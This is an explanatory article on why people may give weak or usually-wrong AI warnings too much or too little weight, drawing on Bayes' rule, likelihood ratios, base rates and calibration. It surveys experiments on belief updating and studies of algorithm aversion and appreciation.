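# Why weak AI warnings can carry too much weight in human judgment, and how to present and test them

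## What is a weak warning, and how much should it change a belief?

An AI warning is a machine-learning system's output that marks something as suspect, such as a shadow on a scan, a card payment, a sentence in a draft, or a photograph in a scientific paper. Most such systems compute a score for each case and raise a warning when the score passes a cut-off that somebody chose. Radiologists, bank staff, editors and users of chat assistants who receive these warnings decide whether to look again, act, or carry on. Many of the warnings are wrong, and a common worry is that people give them too much weight anyway. Several good experiments have found the opposite, so this claim needs testing before anyone designs around it.

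Testing whether weak warnings carry too much weight requires a standard for how much a warning should change a reasonable person's belief. Probability theory provides one, which medical statisticians have long taught doctors to apply to diagnostic tests. An AI warning can be treated as a positive test result. The simplest kind of warning is a *flag*, which marks a case as suspect without giving the probability that the suspicion is right.

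People call a flag "weak" when it is poor evidence, when most flags of its kind turn out false, or when the system assigns it low confidence. A flag has some of these properties without the others more often than one would expect.

### Weak as evidence

Suppose an assistant checks the references in legal briefs, and 2% of references contain an error. That 2% is the *base rate*, the frequency of the problem before anyone has seen a flag. The assistant flags 80% of the faulty references, but also 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 references, 20 are faulty, and the assistant flags 16 of them. It also flags 196 of the 980 sound ones. Only 16 of the 212 flags are correct, so a reader who sees a flag should put the chance of an error at about 7.5%.

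Bayes' rule, the theorem on how evidence should change a probability, gives the same answer in a form that separates the flag from the setting. It needs the *likelihood ratio*, which Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, define as the probability of a test result in people who have the disease divided by its probability in people who do not. Here the ratio is 80% over 20%, or 4. It also needs odds in place of probabilities, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). The rule is then a single multiplication:

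odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The odds of an error start at 2 to 98. The flag multiplies them by 4, making them 8 to 98, so the chance of an error is 8 out of 106, or 7.5%. That is nearly four times the starting chance, but the reference is still more than 90% likely to be sound. A missing flag has a likelihood ratio of 20% over 80%, or a quarter, so it lowers the chance of an error from 2% to about 0.5%.

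A likelihood ratio of 1 means that the result is equally common with and without the problem, so it should not change a belief. Deeks and Altman report a convention that ratios above 10 count as strong evidence in most circumstances. In their example, 28.4% of patients with obstructive airway disease had smoked at least 40 pack-years (packs a day times years), against 1.4% of patients without it, a ratio of about 20. That smoking history should raise a patient's chance of having the disease from 10% to 69%. The ratio is imprecise because only two patients without the disease had smoked that much, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 83. For patients with 20 to 40 pack-years the ratio was 1.01, which is effectively no evidence. Each level of a result has its own likelihood ratio, and so does each level of an AI score. A case just over the cut-off and a case far beyond it may produce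 identical flags, although they warrant different beliefs.

Some AI flags in real use are weak in this sense. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, a 2025 evaluation, tested three detectors of AI-generated images on western blots, the banded pictures that biologists publish as evidence that a protein is present. If one blot in 200 were fake, between 0.6% and 1.0% of the blots that the detectors flagged would be fake. By Bayes' rule, those figures imply likelihood ratios of roughly 1.2 to 2.1, so a flag should barely change an editor's belief that a blot is fake.

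### Usually wrong

The share of flags that turn out right is the *precision* of the system; medical writers call it the positive predictive value. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, give the formula, which in the vocabulary of flags reads:

precision = (base rate × share of true cases flagged) / (base rate × share of true cases flagged + (1 − base rate) × share of other cases flagged)

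Precision depends on the base rate, so a tool's precision in one setting cannot be assumed in another. The liver scan that Altman and Bland use as their example had a precision of 88% in a group where three-quarters of the patients had an abnormal liver. If only a quarter did, its precision would be 45%. Its likelihood ratio is 2.41 in both cases. A positive scan in the original group was therefore right 88% of the time but was still fairly weak evidence, because the chance of an abnormal liver was already 75% before the scan.

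The reverse case matters more for AI warnings. Suppose a condition has a base rate of 1%, and a system flags 90% of the true cases and 5% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 18, well above the conventional threshold for strong evidence. Among 10,000 cases, the system flags 90 of the 100 true ones and 495 of the 9,900 others, so its precision is 90/585, or about 15%. It is a mistake to treat a flag as proof, since more than five in six flags are wrong, but it is also a mistake to dismiss one as a false alarm, since a flagged case is about 15 times as likely to be a true one as it was before the flag.

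A product on the market has similar numbers. In *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) work through the example of an algorithm with regulatory clearance that looks for blood clots in the lung on scans ordered for other reasons. It catches 94% of the clots and wrongly flags 5% of the scans without one. In a hospital where 3% of such scans show a clot, 63% of its flags are false. They also note that the studies companies submit for regulatory approval commonly include about as many patients with the disease as without, which keeps the samples small. At that mix, about 95% of the same algorithm's flags would be correct. A buyer who read only the approval study could therefore expect nearly every flag to be correct, when most flags at this hospital would be false.

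Low precision can lead even specialists to dismiss an alert. *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness*, a 2026 study in intensive care, found that at best about 21 in 100 alerts were true, and called precision at that level "worthless". An alert's worth depends on how common sepsis was among those patients and on what a nurse can do in response. If 2% of the patients had been developing sepsis, an alert that is right 21% of the time would have a likelihood ratio of 13. If 20% had been, the same alert would barely change the probability of sepsis.

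### Low stated confidence

Some systems attach a figure or a phrase to the warning, such as "30% likely to be an error" or "this may be wrong". A *low-confidence warning* is one that the system rates as probably or quite possibly wrong. The rating is only useful if the system is *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often its warnings are correct. When a calibrated assistant marks references as 30% likely to be faulty, 30% of them are faulty.

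Many systems are not calibrated, including some whose output looks like a probability. Klontzas and colleagues warn radiologists that a model's score between 0 and 1 may not match the true likelihood of a diagnosis. A score of 0.6 may mean only that the case ranks above cases that scored 0.5.

A calibrated warning can be strong evidence even when its stated confidence is low. If 2% of references are faulty and the assistant gives this one a 30% chance of being faulty, the odds have risen from 2:98 to 30:70, which takes a likelihood ratio of 21. The warning is still more likely wrong than right, but its likelihood ratio is five times that of the plain flag in the first example. Calibration alone does not guarantee strong evidence, because an assistant that put every reference at 2% would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone tell faulty references from sound ones.

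A reader also has to handle a calibrated probability differently from a flag. The 30% already includes a base rate, so a reader with no other information should adopt it as it stands. But that base rate comes from the collection used for calibration. Suppose the developers tuned the assistant on a collection in which half of the references were faulty. There, 30% is reassuring, because it is lower than the 50% base rate, and it corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.43. If the assistant's scores behave in the same way on ordinary briefs, where 2% of references are faulty, it will still display "30%" for the same evidence, but the reader should end up below 1%.

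### Two ways to measure weight

How much weight a person gives to a warning is measurable if the person states a belief before seeing it and again afterwards. The most common measure comes from research on advice between people. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People’s Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of historical events, showed them another student's estimate, and let them revise. The *weight of advice* is the fraction of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

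weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

One of the questions was when the Suez Canal opened. A student who first answered 1905, saw the advice 1830 and settled on 1885 would have moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, a weight of 0.27, which was the average in the study. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means the two estimates counted equally, and 1 means the person adopted the advice completely.

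The measure works well when the final answer lies between the first estimate and the advice, as it did in over 95% of Yaniv's cases. It breaks down when the advice is close to the first estimate, because it then divides by a very small number. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a study of forecasting with AI help, therefore drops rounds where the two were less than five units apart and clips all ratios to the range from 0 to 1. This makes the averages stable but hides anyone who overshot the advice or moved away from it.

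For warnings there is a more basic difficulty. A flag has no number to move towards, and even where there is one, the weight of advice does not show how far the person should have moved. The *log-odds weight* does. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so that a given piece of evidence shifts the log odds by the same amount wherever the person starts. The weight is the shift that the person made divided by the shift that the evidence warranted:

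log-odds weight = (log of final odds − log of first odds) / log of the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule prescribes a weight of 1. A higher weight is *overweighting*, and a lower one is *underweighting*. In the earlier example of the assistant, the base rate was 2% and the likelihood ratio was 4. If a reader starts at 2% and ends at 40% after seeing the flag, their log odds (using natural logarithms) rise from −3.89 to −0.41, a shift of 3.49. The flag warranted a shift of only 1.39, so the reader has a weight of about 2.5, meaning they counted the flag about 2.5 times. A reader who ended at 4% would have a weight of about 0.5.

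The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. If the assistant had shown an uncalibrated score of 80% next to the flag, the reader who went from 2% to 40% would have moved 38 of the 78 points toward that score, a weight of advice of 0.49. This would suggest that the reader split the difference with the assistant, even though the same reader counted the flag two and a half times.

A person can have a log-odds weight of 1 and still end with the wrong belief. Someone who wrongly thinks that 20% of references are faulty, and who moves to 50% on seeing the flag, has given the flag exactly the right weight but ends far above the correct 7.5%. The error comes from the starting belief, so rewording the flag would not fix it. The log-odds weight is also unstable for the weakest flags. With a likelihood ratio of 1.2, a small move from 2% to 4% gives a weight of nearly 4. For flags like those of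 the blot detectors, the change in percentage points is a useful check.

### Evidence the person has already seen

The reader usually knows more than the base rate, having also looked at the case. Suppose an editor notices an odd volume number in a reference, a sign that is also four times as common in faulty references as in sound ones. This raises the editor's estimate that the reference is faulty to 7.5%. Then the assistant flags the same reference. If the flag rests on something unrelated to the volume number, the editor should multiply the odds by 4 again, which gives about 25%. If the assistant flagged the reference because of the volume number, the editor has learned nothing new and should stay at 7.5%.

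Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the two pieces of evidence are *conditionally independent*. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* (Salinas and Stanford, 2024) explains that, once the true state of the case is known, the chance of one result must be the same whether or not the other has occurred. For an editor and an assistant, this means that sound references that look wrong to the editor must be no more likely than other sound references to look wrong to the assistant. This condition is hard to meet when both are reading the same page.

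Medical data show how much two overlapping signs can overstate a risk when they are treated as independent. Newman and Kohn (2018), in *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules*, use data on 5,556 fetuses and two ultrasound signs of Down syndrome, a thick layer of fluid at the neck and a missing nasal bone. On their own, the signs have likelihood ratios of 7.0 and 27.8. Multiplying them gives 194, which would raise a 6% chance of Down syndrome to 92.5%. For fetuses with both signs, the measured ratio was 68.8 and the chance was 81%. Once a doctor knows about the neck fluid, the missing bone multiplies the odds by about 10 instead of 28. Newman and Kohn suggest that some normal fetuses develop slowly and so show both signs, which means that one false alarm makes the other more likely.

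They find the same pattern when the earlier evidence is a clinician's own judgment. A positive urine dipstick had a likelihood ratio of 2.5 for infection when clinicians had thought infection unlikely, but only 1.6 when the patient's symptoms had already made them suspect it. Painful urination and a positive dipstick may both be signs of the same inflammation, in which case the test partly duplicates information the clinician already has from the symptoms. Differences in how severe the infections were could also produce these figures.

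The right discount depends on how much the signals overlap. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) derives it in a model where a person and an AI each hold one signal. If the signals are equally informative, the correct weight on the log of each likelihood ratio is 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the overlap. Each signal therefore counts in full when there is no overlap and by half when the overlap is complete, so two fully overlapping signals count as one. At an overlap of one half, the editor with the odd volume number should raise their estimate from 7.5% to about 11.5%.

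*Correlation neglect* means treating overlapping evidence as independent, and it can make an AI's help harmful. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives the expected error of a person who does this. One term in the formula shrinks as the AI becomes more informative, and another grows with the overlap. If the person's prior knowledge, their own signal and the AI's signal are all equally informative, the formula implies that the person does worse with the AI than alone once the overlap exceeds three-quarters.

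Overlap also complicates every experiment that sets out to show over- or underweighting. The editor's move from 7.5% to 11.5% was correct, but an experimenter who divided it by the shift that a likelihood ratio of 4 warrants would get a log-odds weight of 0.33 and report strong underweighting. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), in which people judged images with the help of AI recommendations, states that the AI's stated accuracy determines the right answer only if its recommendation is independent, given the truth, of what the participant has seen in the image. Participants who give an AI less weight than its stated accuracy seems to warrant may therefore be neglecting it, or they may be sensibly allowing for the fact that it looked at the same image.

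## Do people overreact to weak evidence of any kind?

Experiments with cards, coins and coloured balls avoid the problem of overlapping evidence. Participants know only what the experimenter tells them, so Bayes' rule gives a single right answer. If people overreact to weak evidence in general, they should also do so in these tasks, and overreaction to an AI's warnings would be one example.

The broadest study of the question finds that people overreact to evidence only when it is very weak. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, combine three experiments with data from betting and options markets. In all of them, beliefs moved too far in response to weak signals and not far enough in response to strong ones.

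### One card from an unknown deck

In the first experiment, 500 online participants were shown two decks of cards. One had more spades than diamonds, and the other had the proportions reversed. A computer picked a deck at random and showed the participant one card from it, and the participant estimated the percentage chance that it had picked each deck. If spades make up 55% of the first deck and 45% of the second, a spade has a likelihood ratio of 55/45, or 1.22, and should raise the chance that the computer picked the first deck from 50% to 55%.

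The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the right answer hard to read off. Over 12 rounds, the signals ranged from nearly worthless (right 50.5% of the time) to strong (right 95%). More accurate answers gave participants a better chance of a $100 bonus.

Almost all participants moved in the right direction, and on average they moved further for stronger signals, but the difference was too small. In log-odds terms, they treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. Overweighting gave way to underweighting at signals that are right 64% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. Near that point the bias is slight. In a 2023 draft of the article, Augenblick and colleagues report clear overweighting only below 60%, no clear bias between 60% and 67%, and underweighting above that.

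A power function fits the averages well. "Strength" here means the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a worthless signal has a strength of 0:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

For a signal that is right 55% of the time, the true strength is 0.20 and the function gives 0.26, which corresponds to a belief of 56.5%. The same calculation for other signals, always from an even start, gives:

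| Signal is right | Likelihood ratio | Belief under Bayes' rule | Belief from the fitted function | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of the time | 1.04 | 51% | 51.9% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 1.22 | 55% | 56.5% | 1.3 |
| 75% | 3 | 75% | 72.0% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 9 | 90% | 83.2% | 0.73 |

The overreaction to weak evidence is small in absolute terms. A 51% signal should move a belief by one percentage point, and participants moved theirs by about two. On the fitted curve, the overreaction never exceeds about 1.5 points, while the underreaction to a 90% signal is nearly 7. When the two decks were identical, so that the card was worthless as evidence, 96% of participants correctly answered exactly 50%.

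A follow-up with another 500 participants used two, three or four decks, so the deck in question had a starting probability of 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4. The pattern held and was somewhat stronger, with a factor of 0.89, an exponent of 0.61 and a switch at 68%.

Older experiments of this type mostly found underweighting. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, reviewed decades of them and concluded that underinference is "by far the dominant direction of bias". When he pooled experiments with even starting odds, he found an average log-odds weight of 0.20, or 0.38 in those that paid for accuracy. Many of these experiments showed people a series of draws. With a single draw, the weight was 0.70, or 0.86 with payment. Augenblick and colleagues point out that none of the papers in his survey that used a single draw from mirror-image options tested a signal that was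 right less than 60% of the time. The older experiments therefore left out the range in which overweighting appears, and the new results agree with them in the range they covered.

### Knowing the direction but not the distance

Augenblick and colleagues attribute the pattern to people knowing which way a signal points but being less sure how strong it is. A participant who sees a spade knows at once that it favours the deck with more spades. Working out how strongly takes a calculation with fractions such as 202/337, and most people make a rough guess instead. If they realise the guess is rough, they move it towards the middling strength they would have expected before looking closely at the signal. This raises their guesses about weak signals and lowers their guesses about strong ones.

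The power function follows from this account if both the true strengths and the errors in people's guesses have bell-shaped distributions on a logarithmic scale. The exponent is then the weight that a careful person would put on their own guess:

exponent = variance of true strengths / (variance of true strengths + variance of guessing errors)

The exponent is 1 for someone who guesses perfectly and 0 for someone whose guesses are useless, so that they treat every signal as middling. The pattern should therefore be stronger in people who guess less precisely. It was stronger in participants with more erratic answers or lower scores on a short reasoning test, and in everyone during the early rounds.

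Imprecise guesses can also come from limited attention. If a signal's strength depends on several components and a person notices only some of them, the exponent in this model equals the share that the person notices. An exponent of 0.76 would mean that the person notices about three-quarters of the components.

### Basketball fans and market prices

Problems about card decks resemble a maths exam, so the researchers used basketball for the third experiment. They asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after each made or missed shot in a series of game situations. A first-quarter basket is weak evidence of who will win, while one near the end can decide the game. The correct answers came from a calculator built on past professional games. Fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the correct weight and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of it.

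The factor was 0.40 and the exponent 0.41, so overweighting stops at a likelihood ratio of about 1.24, compared with 1.8 in the first card experiment. The stopping point therefore depends on the task, and the 64% figure is a poor guide to where it would be for AI flags.

In real markets nobody knows what the right belief is at any given moment, so Augenblick and colleagues use an indirect test. They measure the movement of beliefs by adding up the squared changes in probability. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0 once the result is known. A person who follows Bayes' rule changes their beliefs only because they have learned something, so on average the movement of their beliefs equals the fall in their uncertainty.

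Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and gets a clue that is right 60% of the time. A sound forecaster moves to 60% or 40%, then to 0% or 100% when the result comes in. The squared changes add up to 0.25 on average, which equals the uncertainty at the start. A forecaster who overreacts to the clue and moves to 70% or 30% has to make larger corrections later, and their squared changes add up to 0.29 on average.

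The researchers applied this test to over 5 million transactions on about 260,000 sports events, and to about 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was weak evidence about it. Near the end, they generally moved too little. The switch came around the end of the third quarter in basketball betting, close to where the fans had switched, and about ten trading days before expiry in the options market. Traders with real money at stake showed the same pattern as paid volunteers, but the market evidence is less direct because prices reflect attitudes to risk as well as beliefs, and other errors can also make them move too much.

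### Weak signals are not the same as rare problems

Augenblick and colleagues' results concern signals with low likelihood ratios, whereas many AI flags are usually wrong mainly because the problem is rare. Applied to the examples in the previous section, the fitted function from the first card experiment gives mixed predictions:

- For the weakest western blot detector (base rate 0.5%, likelihood ratio about 1.2), it predicts a belief of 0.64% instead of the correct 0.60%.
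- For the reference checker (base rate 2%, likelihood ratio 4), it predicts 5.9% instead of 7.5%.
- For the system with the strongest flags (base rate 1%, likelihood ratio 18), it predicts about 7% instead of 15%.

Most of the last system's flags are wrong, yet the function predicts that people would believe them too little. These predictions go beyond the data, since no participant in the card experiments started with a probability below 25%. Still, they show that overweighting weak signals cannot by itself explain a large overreaction to flags that are usually wrong.

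*Base-rate neglect*, which means giving too little weight to how common something was before the new evidence arrived, could explain one. In a classic 1973 study, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people for the chance that a personality sketch described an engineer. They told one group that the sketch came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another that the pool had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. For any given sketch, the second group's odds that it described an engineer should have been more than five times the first group's. But the base rates had little influence, and people judged mainly by how well the sketch matched their picture of an engineer.

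Economists measure the error by putting a separate weight on the starting odds:

log of final odds = a × log of starting odds + b × log of likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule sets both a and b to 1. Suppose a reader of the reference checker's flags gives the flag the right weight but gives the 2% base rate only half its proper weight. This reader would estimate 36%, when the right answer is 7.5%. An experimenter who assumed the reader had used the base rate correctly would calculate a log-odds weight of 2.4 for the flag and wrongly report that the reader had overweighted it.

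Estimates of a vary widely between tasks. Augenblick and colleagues found only mild neglect of the base rate, with a at 0.94 in the follow-up card experiment and about 0.98 among the basketball fans. If the reader of the reference checker behaved as the follow-up's estimates imply, underweighting the flag would lower their answer and neglecting the base rate would raise it. The two errors would nearly cancel, giving an answer of about 7%. But participants in that experiment could see the base rate on the screen as a number of decks. Readers who have to remember that faulty references are rare may neglect the base rate more.

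Practice may not fix the problem either. In *Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2022), participants received repeated feedback on a task where the main error is neglecting base rates, and the error persisted.

### Which assumptions does a bare flag meet?

Augenblick and colleagues say their theory applies when people pay attention to the signal, can easily tell which way it points, can form a reasonable estimate of its strength, and are at least partly aware that the estimate is imperfect. The theory makes no general prediction when one of these conditions fails. For example, people who overlook a very weak signal underreact to it, and people who are unsure which way a signal points tend to react less to it.

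A bare AI flag clearly meets the condition about direction, since a red mark beside a reference can only mean that something may be wrong with it. It also usually gets attention, at least while flags are few. It is doubtful that a flag meets the condition about estimating strength. The card players could see how many spades each deck held, and the basketball fans had watched many games, but a reader who sees a red mark with no score and no record of past flags has almost no way to estimate how strong the evidence is.

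In the model, someone in that position assumes every flag has the same moderate strength, so flags with likelihood ratios of 1.2 and 18 would shift their judgment equally. Whether they overreact depends on the strength they assume, and Augenblick and colleagues only loosely explain where that default comes from. A person who thinks AI systems are highly accurate would overweight most weak flags, while a sceptic would underweight some of them.

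*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), a theoretical paper, reaches a similar conclusion about people who are told how accurate a source is but do not fully trust the figure, and rely partly on their own view of the source. They underreact if they think the source is worthless and overreact if they think it is infallible.

### What a signal says and how reliable it is

A warning's content can be more or less alarming, and its reliability depends on how often such warnings are right. Psychologists call how alarming it is its "strength", a narrower sense of the word than the one above, and call its reliability its "weight". The terms come from *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 2012, reprinted from 1992), in which Griffin and Tversky argued that people attend too much to strength and too little to weight.

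In one of Griffin and Tversky's tests, described by Benjamin, participants saw the results of between 3 and 33 spins of a coin biased 60 to 40 and judged which side it favored. The proportion of heads is the strength of this evidence, and the number of spins is its weight. Under Bayes' rule, doubling the number of spins while keeping the proportion the same should double the log odds. Griffin and Tversky's estimates imply that it raised them by only about 24%. Benjamin could not reproduce those estimates from the published data and obtained a figure nearer 12%, which implies even greater neglect of sample size. Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001), in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets*, tested the idea in laboratory markets, where strength and weight affected traders' confidence and the prices they set.

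*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) shows that neglecting a single feature produces the familiar pattern of overreacting only to weak signals, but neglecting several can make people overreact to strong signals too.

In an earlier presentation of what appears to be the same project, Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, describe an experiment in which participants judged from monthly profits whether a firm was good or bad. A surprisingly good month is weaker evidence of a good firm when profits persist from month to month, because some of last month's luck carries over. Participants took partial account of the size of the surprise and almost none of the persistence, which they treated as if it were always about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a simplified version of the formula:

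strength of evidence = surprise × (1 − persistence) + (1 − persistence)² / 2

When persistence is 0.9, a small surprise of 0.2 has a strength of 0.025, and a large surprise of 2 has a strength of 0.205. Someone who assumes a persistence of 0.6 would estimate 0.16 and 0.88 instead. Both estimates are too high, and the error is five times as large for the large surprise. A reader who reacts to an AI's alarming score and ignores its false alarm rate would make the same kind of mistake, and would overreact most to high scores from poor detectors.

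Whether people overreact also depends on the task. *The Inference‐Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026) reports that participants given the same signals underreacted when they inferred the present state of something and overreacted when they forecast a future outcome. An alert that a patient will develop sepsis might therefore get more weight than an equally informative alert that a reference already contains an error, although the experiment did not involve alerts.

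Worthless signals can move people in some settings, although 96% of the card players ignored them. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), an experiment on how narratives shape beliefs, participants departed most from Bayes' rule in a condition built around a story, particularly after signals that carried no information. More participants in that condition responded to an uninformative signal by returning their estimate to 50%, as if the signal had erased what they knew. A reader who did this on seeing a worthless flag would raise their estimate of the chance that a reference is faulty from 2% to 50%.

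### When weak evidence counts for too little

People also underestimate how quickly weak signs add up. In one experiment that Benjamin reviews, Kahneman and Tversky described two decks of cards. Two-thirds of the cards were marked "X" in the first deck and one-third in the second. Participants who were told that 4 of 6 cards drawn had an X gave a median chance of 68% that the cards came from the first deck, when the right answer was 80%. With 8 of 12 cards, the median was 70% and the right answer was 94%. With 40 of 60, the median was still 70%, though the first deck was all but certain. Participants seem to have judged by the proportion of X's, which is the same in all three samples.

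The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein have studied a version of this failure that matters for rare problems, in which people miss that two weak signs of a rare event can together be strong evidence. Suppose two unrelated detectors, each with a likelihood ratio of 18, look for a condition with a base rate of 1%. When both flag the same case, the odds go from 1:99 to 324:99, and the chance of the condition is 77%, against 15% after a single flag. Someone who had learned to think of each detector as "usually wrong" could dismiss a case that is probably real. Two AI systems with similar training data may share errors, though, and the chance would then be lower.

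Weak evidence for a claim can leave people less convinced than no evidence at all. The psychologist Lombrozo (2013) describes this as the *weak evidence effect*, along with the related *faint praise effect*. Similarly, when people hear a strong case for one side of a dispute and then a weak case for the other, the weak case often makes them more confident in the first side, even though people who hear only the weak case find it mildly persuasive.

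This reaction can be reasonable. If an advocate who could have chosen any argument offers a weak one, the listener may infer that there was nothing better. Similarly, if an assistant's only stated reason for doubting a reference is an unusual page range, a reader may conclude that the rest of the reference is correct, and trust it more than they would have without the flag.

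## Do people trust advice more because it comes from a machine?

People who think AI systems are highly accurate would give most weak flags too much weight, so it matters whether people trust advice more when it comes from a machine.

The two best-known findings on this question seem to contradict each other. One is *algorithm appreciation*, in which people give the same advice more weight when it is labeled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person. The other is *algorithm aversion*, in which people prefer human judgment to an algorithm that does as well or better, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake.

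### After people see an algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people could bet on a statistical model or on a human. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers and used application data to predict how past students had ranked in their class, on a scale from 0 to 100. A quarter of them made 15 practice predictions and saw the right answers. Another quarter saw the model's predictions with the right answers, another did both, and the rest skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

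In the practice round, the model's average error was 23 points, against 27 for the participants who could compare their predictions with the model's. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same thing happened when participants ranked American states by airline passengers, a task in which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw that the model's were more accurate, but people who saw both were still among the least likely to choose the model.

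In the first study, seeing the model err lowered confidence in it from about 3.1 to about 2.6 on a five-point scale. Participants who saw their own, larger errors did not become significantly less confident in themselves.

The loss of confidence partly corrected an overestimate. Participants who had skipped the practice thought the model would come within 5 points of the truth 47% of the time, and those who had seen only the model's predictions thought 28%. The bonuses the model would have earned imply a true figure of about 18%. Seeing the model's errors therefore made people's beliefs about it more accurate, though still too favourable. It also made their choices worse, because it led some to reject the model in favour of their own predictions, which came within 5 points only about 14% of the time.

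### The same advice under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) measured the weight of advice in several tasks. All participants in an experiment saw the same number, and only its labeled source differed. In the first experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph. The advice was 163 pounds, the average of 415 earlier guesses and one pound off the actual weight. Because averaging is a simple algorithm, the researchers could truthfully attribute the advice to either people or an algorithm.

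| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, human label | Weight of advice, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Next week's chart position of pop songs | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much one stranger would like another as a date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| The photograph again, with one other participant as the human adviser | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

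The label also affected how sure people were. In the first experiment, participants' confidence in their estimates rose by about 9 points out of 100 after advice from "an algorithm" and by about 4 after the same advice from people. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academics to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the academics wrongly predicted that people would give the algorithm less weight.

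Professionals behaved differently in another experiment, in which 301 lay people and 70 people working in American national security made forecasts on subjects such as Brexit and Tesla's sales. The lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. When the advice came from an algorithm, the lay people made more accurate forecasts than the professionals did. The two groups differed in more than expertise, so the cause is uncertain. The result still matters here because many AI warnings are meant for professionals.

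### Why both findings can be true

Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion to algorithms mainly among people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Participants who had not seen it perform either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. This is consistent with the results of Logg and colleagues, whose participants had no record of the algorithm's performance.

Whether people choose an algorithm's advice also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, without any feedback, and let 403 participants choose which estimate would set their bonus. The algorithm's estimate was chosen by 88% of those who could otherwise use another participant's, and by 66% of those who could otherwise use their own. Both groups had about the same confidence in the algorithm, but people trusted themselves more than they trusted a stranger.

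Dietvorst and colleagues found something similar when they varied the payment rule. When the target was easier, participants were more confident in their own predictions and fewer chose the model, although their confidence in the model did not change. Some apparent distrust of algorithms therefore comes from people's confidence in their own judgment. Self-confidence does not explain all of it, because people who had seen the model err were also less likely to choose it over a stranger's predictions.

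The two teams also measured different things. Suppose someone moves 45% of the way toward an algorithm's estimate and 30% of the way toward a person's. Measured by weight of advice, they show algorithm appreciation. But their own first estimate still counts for more than half of the final answer, so they might well keep it if they had to choose between it and the algorithm's. An experimenter who recorded only that choice could report algorithm aversion in the same person.

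A regular user of an AI tool has usually seen some of its flags turn out wrong, and weighs each new flag against their own judgment. Both conditions reduced reliance on the algorithm in these experiments, and repeated false alarms may make users respond even less. The appreciation experiments are a better guide to how people treat a tool that is new to them.

### Hundreds of comparisons

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI to humans only when the AI seems more capable than a person at the task and the task does not seem to need personal treatment.

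They measured preference with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI, with a d of 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise they preferred humans, with a d of −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37). If the ratings follow bell curves, a d of 0.27 means that a randomly chosen person rating the AI would give a higher score than a randomly chosen person rating the human about 58% of the time, and a d of −0.50 means this would happen about 36% of the time.

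People did not always prefer AI when it seemed capable. In an analysis without eight outliers, Qin and colleagues found aversion to AI (d = −0.43) for tasks where it seemed capable but people wanted personal treatment. Results also varied widely between studies. Even when AI seemed capable and people did not want personal treatment, the 80% prediction interval for a new study ran from −0.14 to 0.67, so a new study could find mild aversion. According to MIT Sloan's summary, coders rated how capable AI seemed at each task, which is a weakness because participants in the original studies may have judged it differently.

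AI warnings are used in both kinds of task. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) lists fraud detection among the tasks for which people tend to favour AI, and medical diagnosis among those for which they resist it. Jackson Lu, one of Qin's co-authors, says people resist AI because they want a doctor or recruiter who sees them as individuals. That explains a patient's reaction better than a radiologist's, since the radiologist is not the one being diagnosed.

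Appreciation was also stronger for physical robots than for software, and for attitudes than for behaviour. It was stronger when each participant judged only one source, and in countries with low unemployment. Aversion was stronger in countries with more education and internet use. The finding on robots conflicts with *Not all AI is created equal*, a meta-analysis of 440 results on consumers' responses to AI. That study found mild aversion overall (d = −0.21) and the most negative responses to robots.

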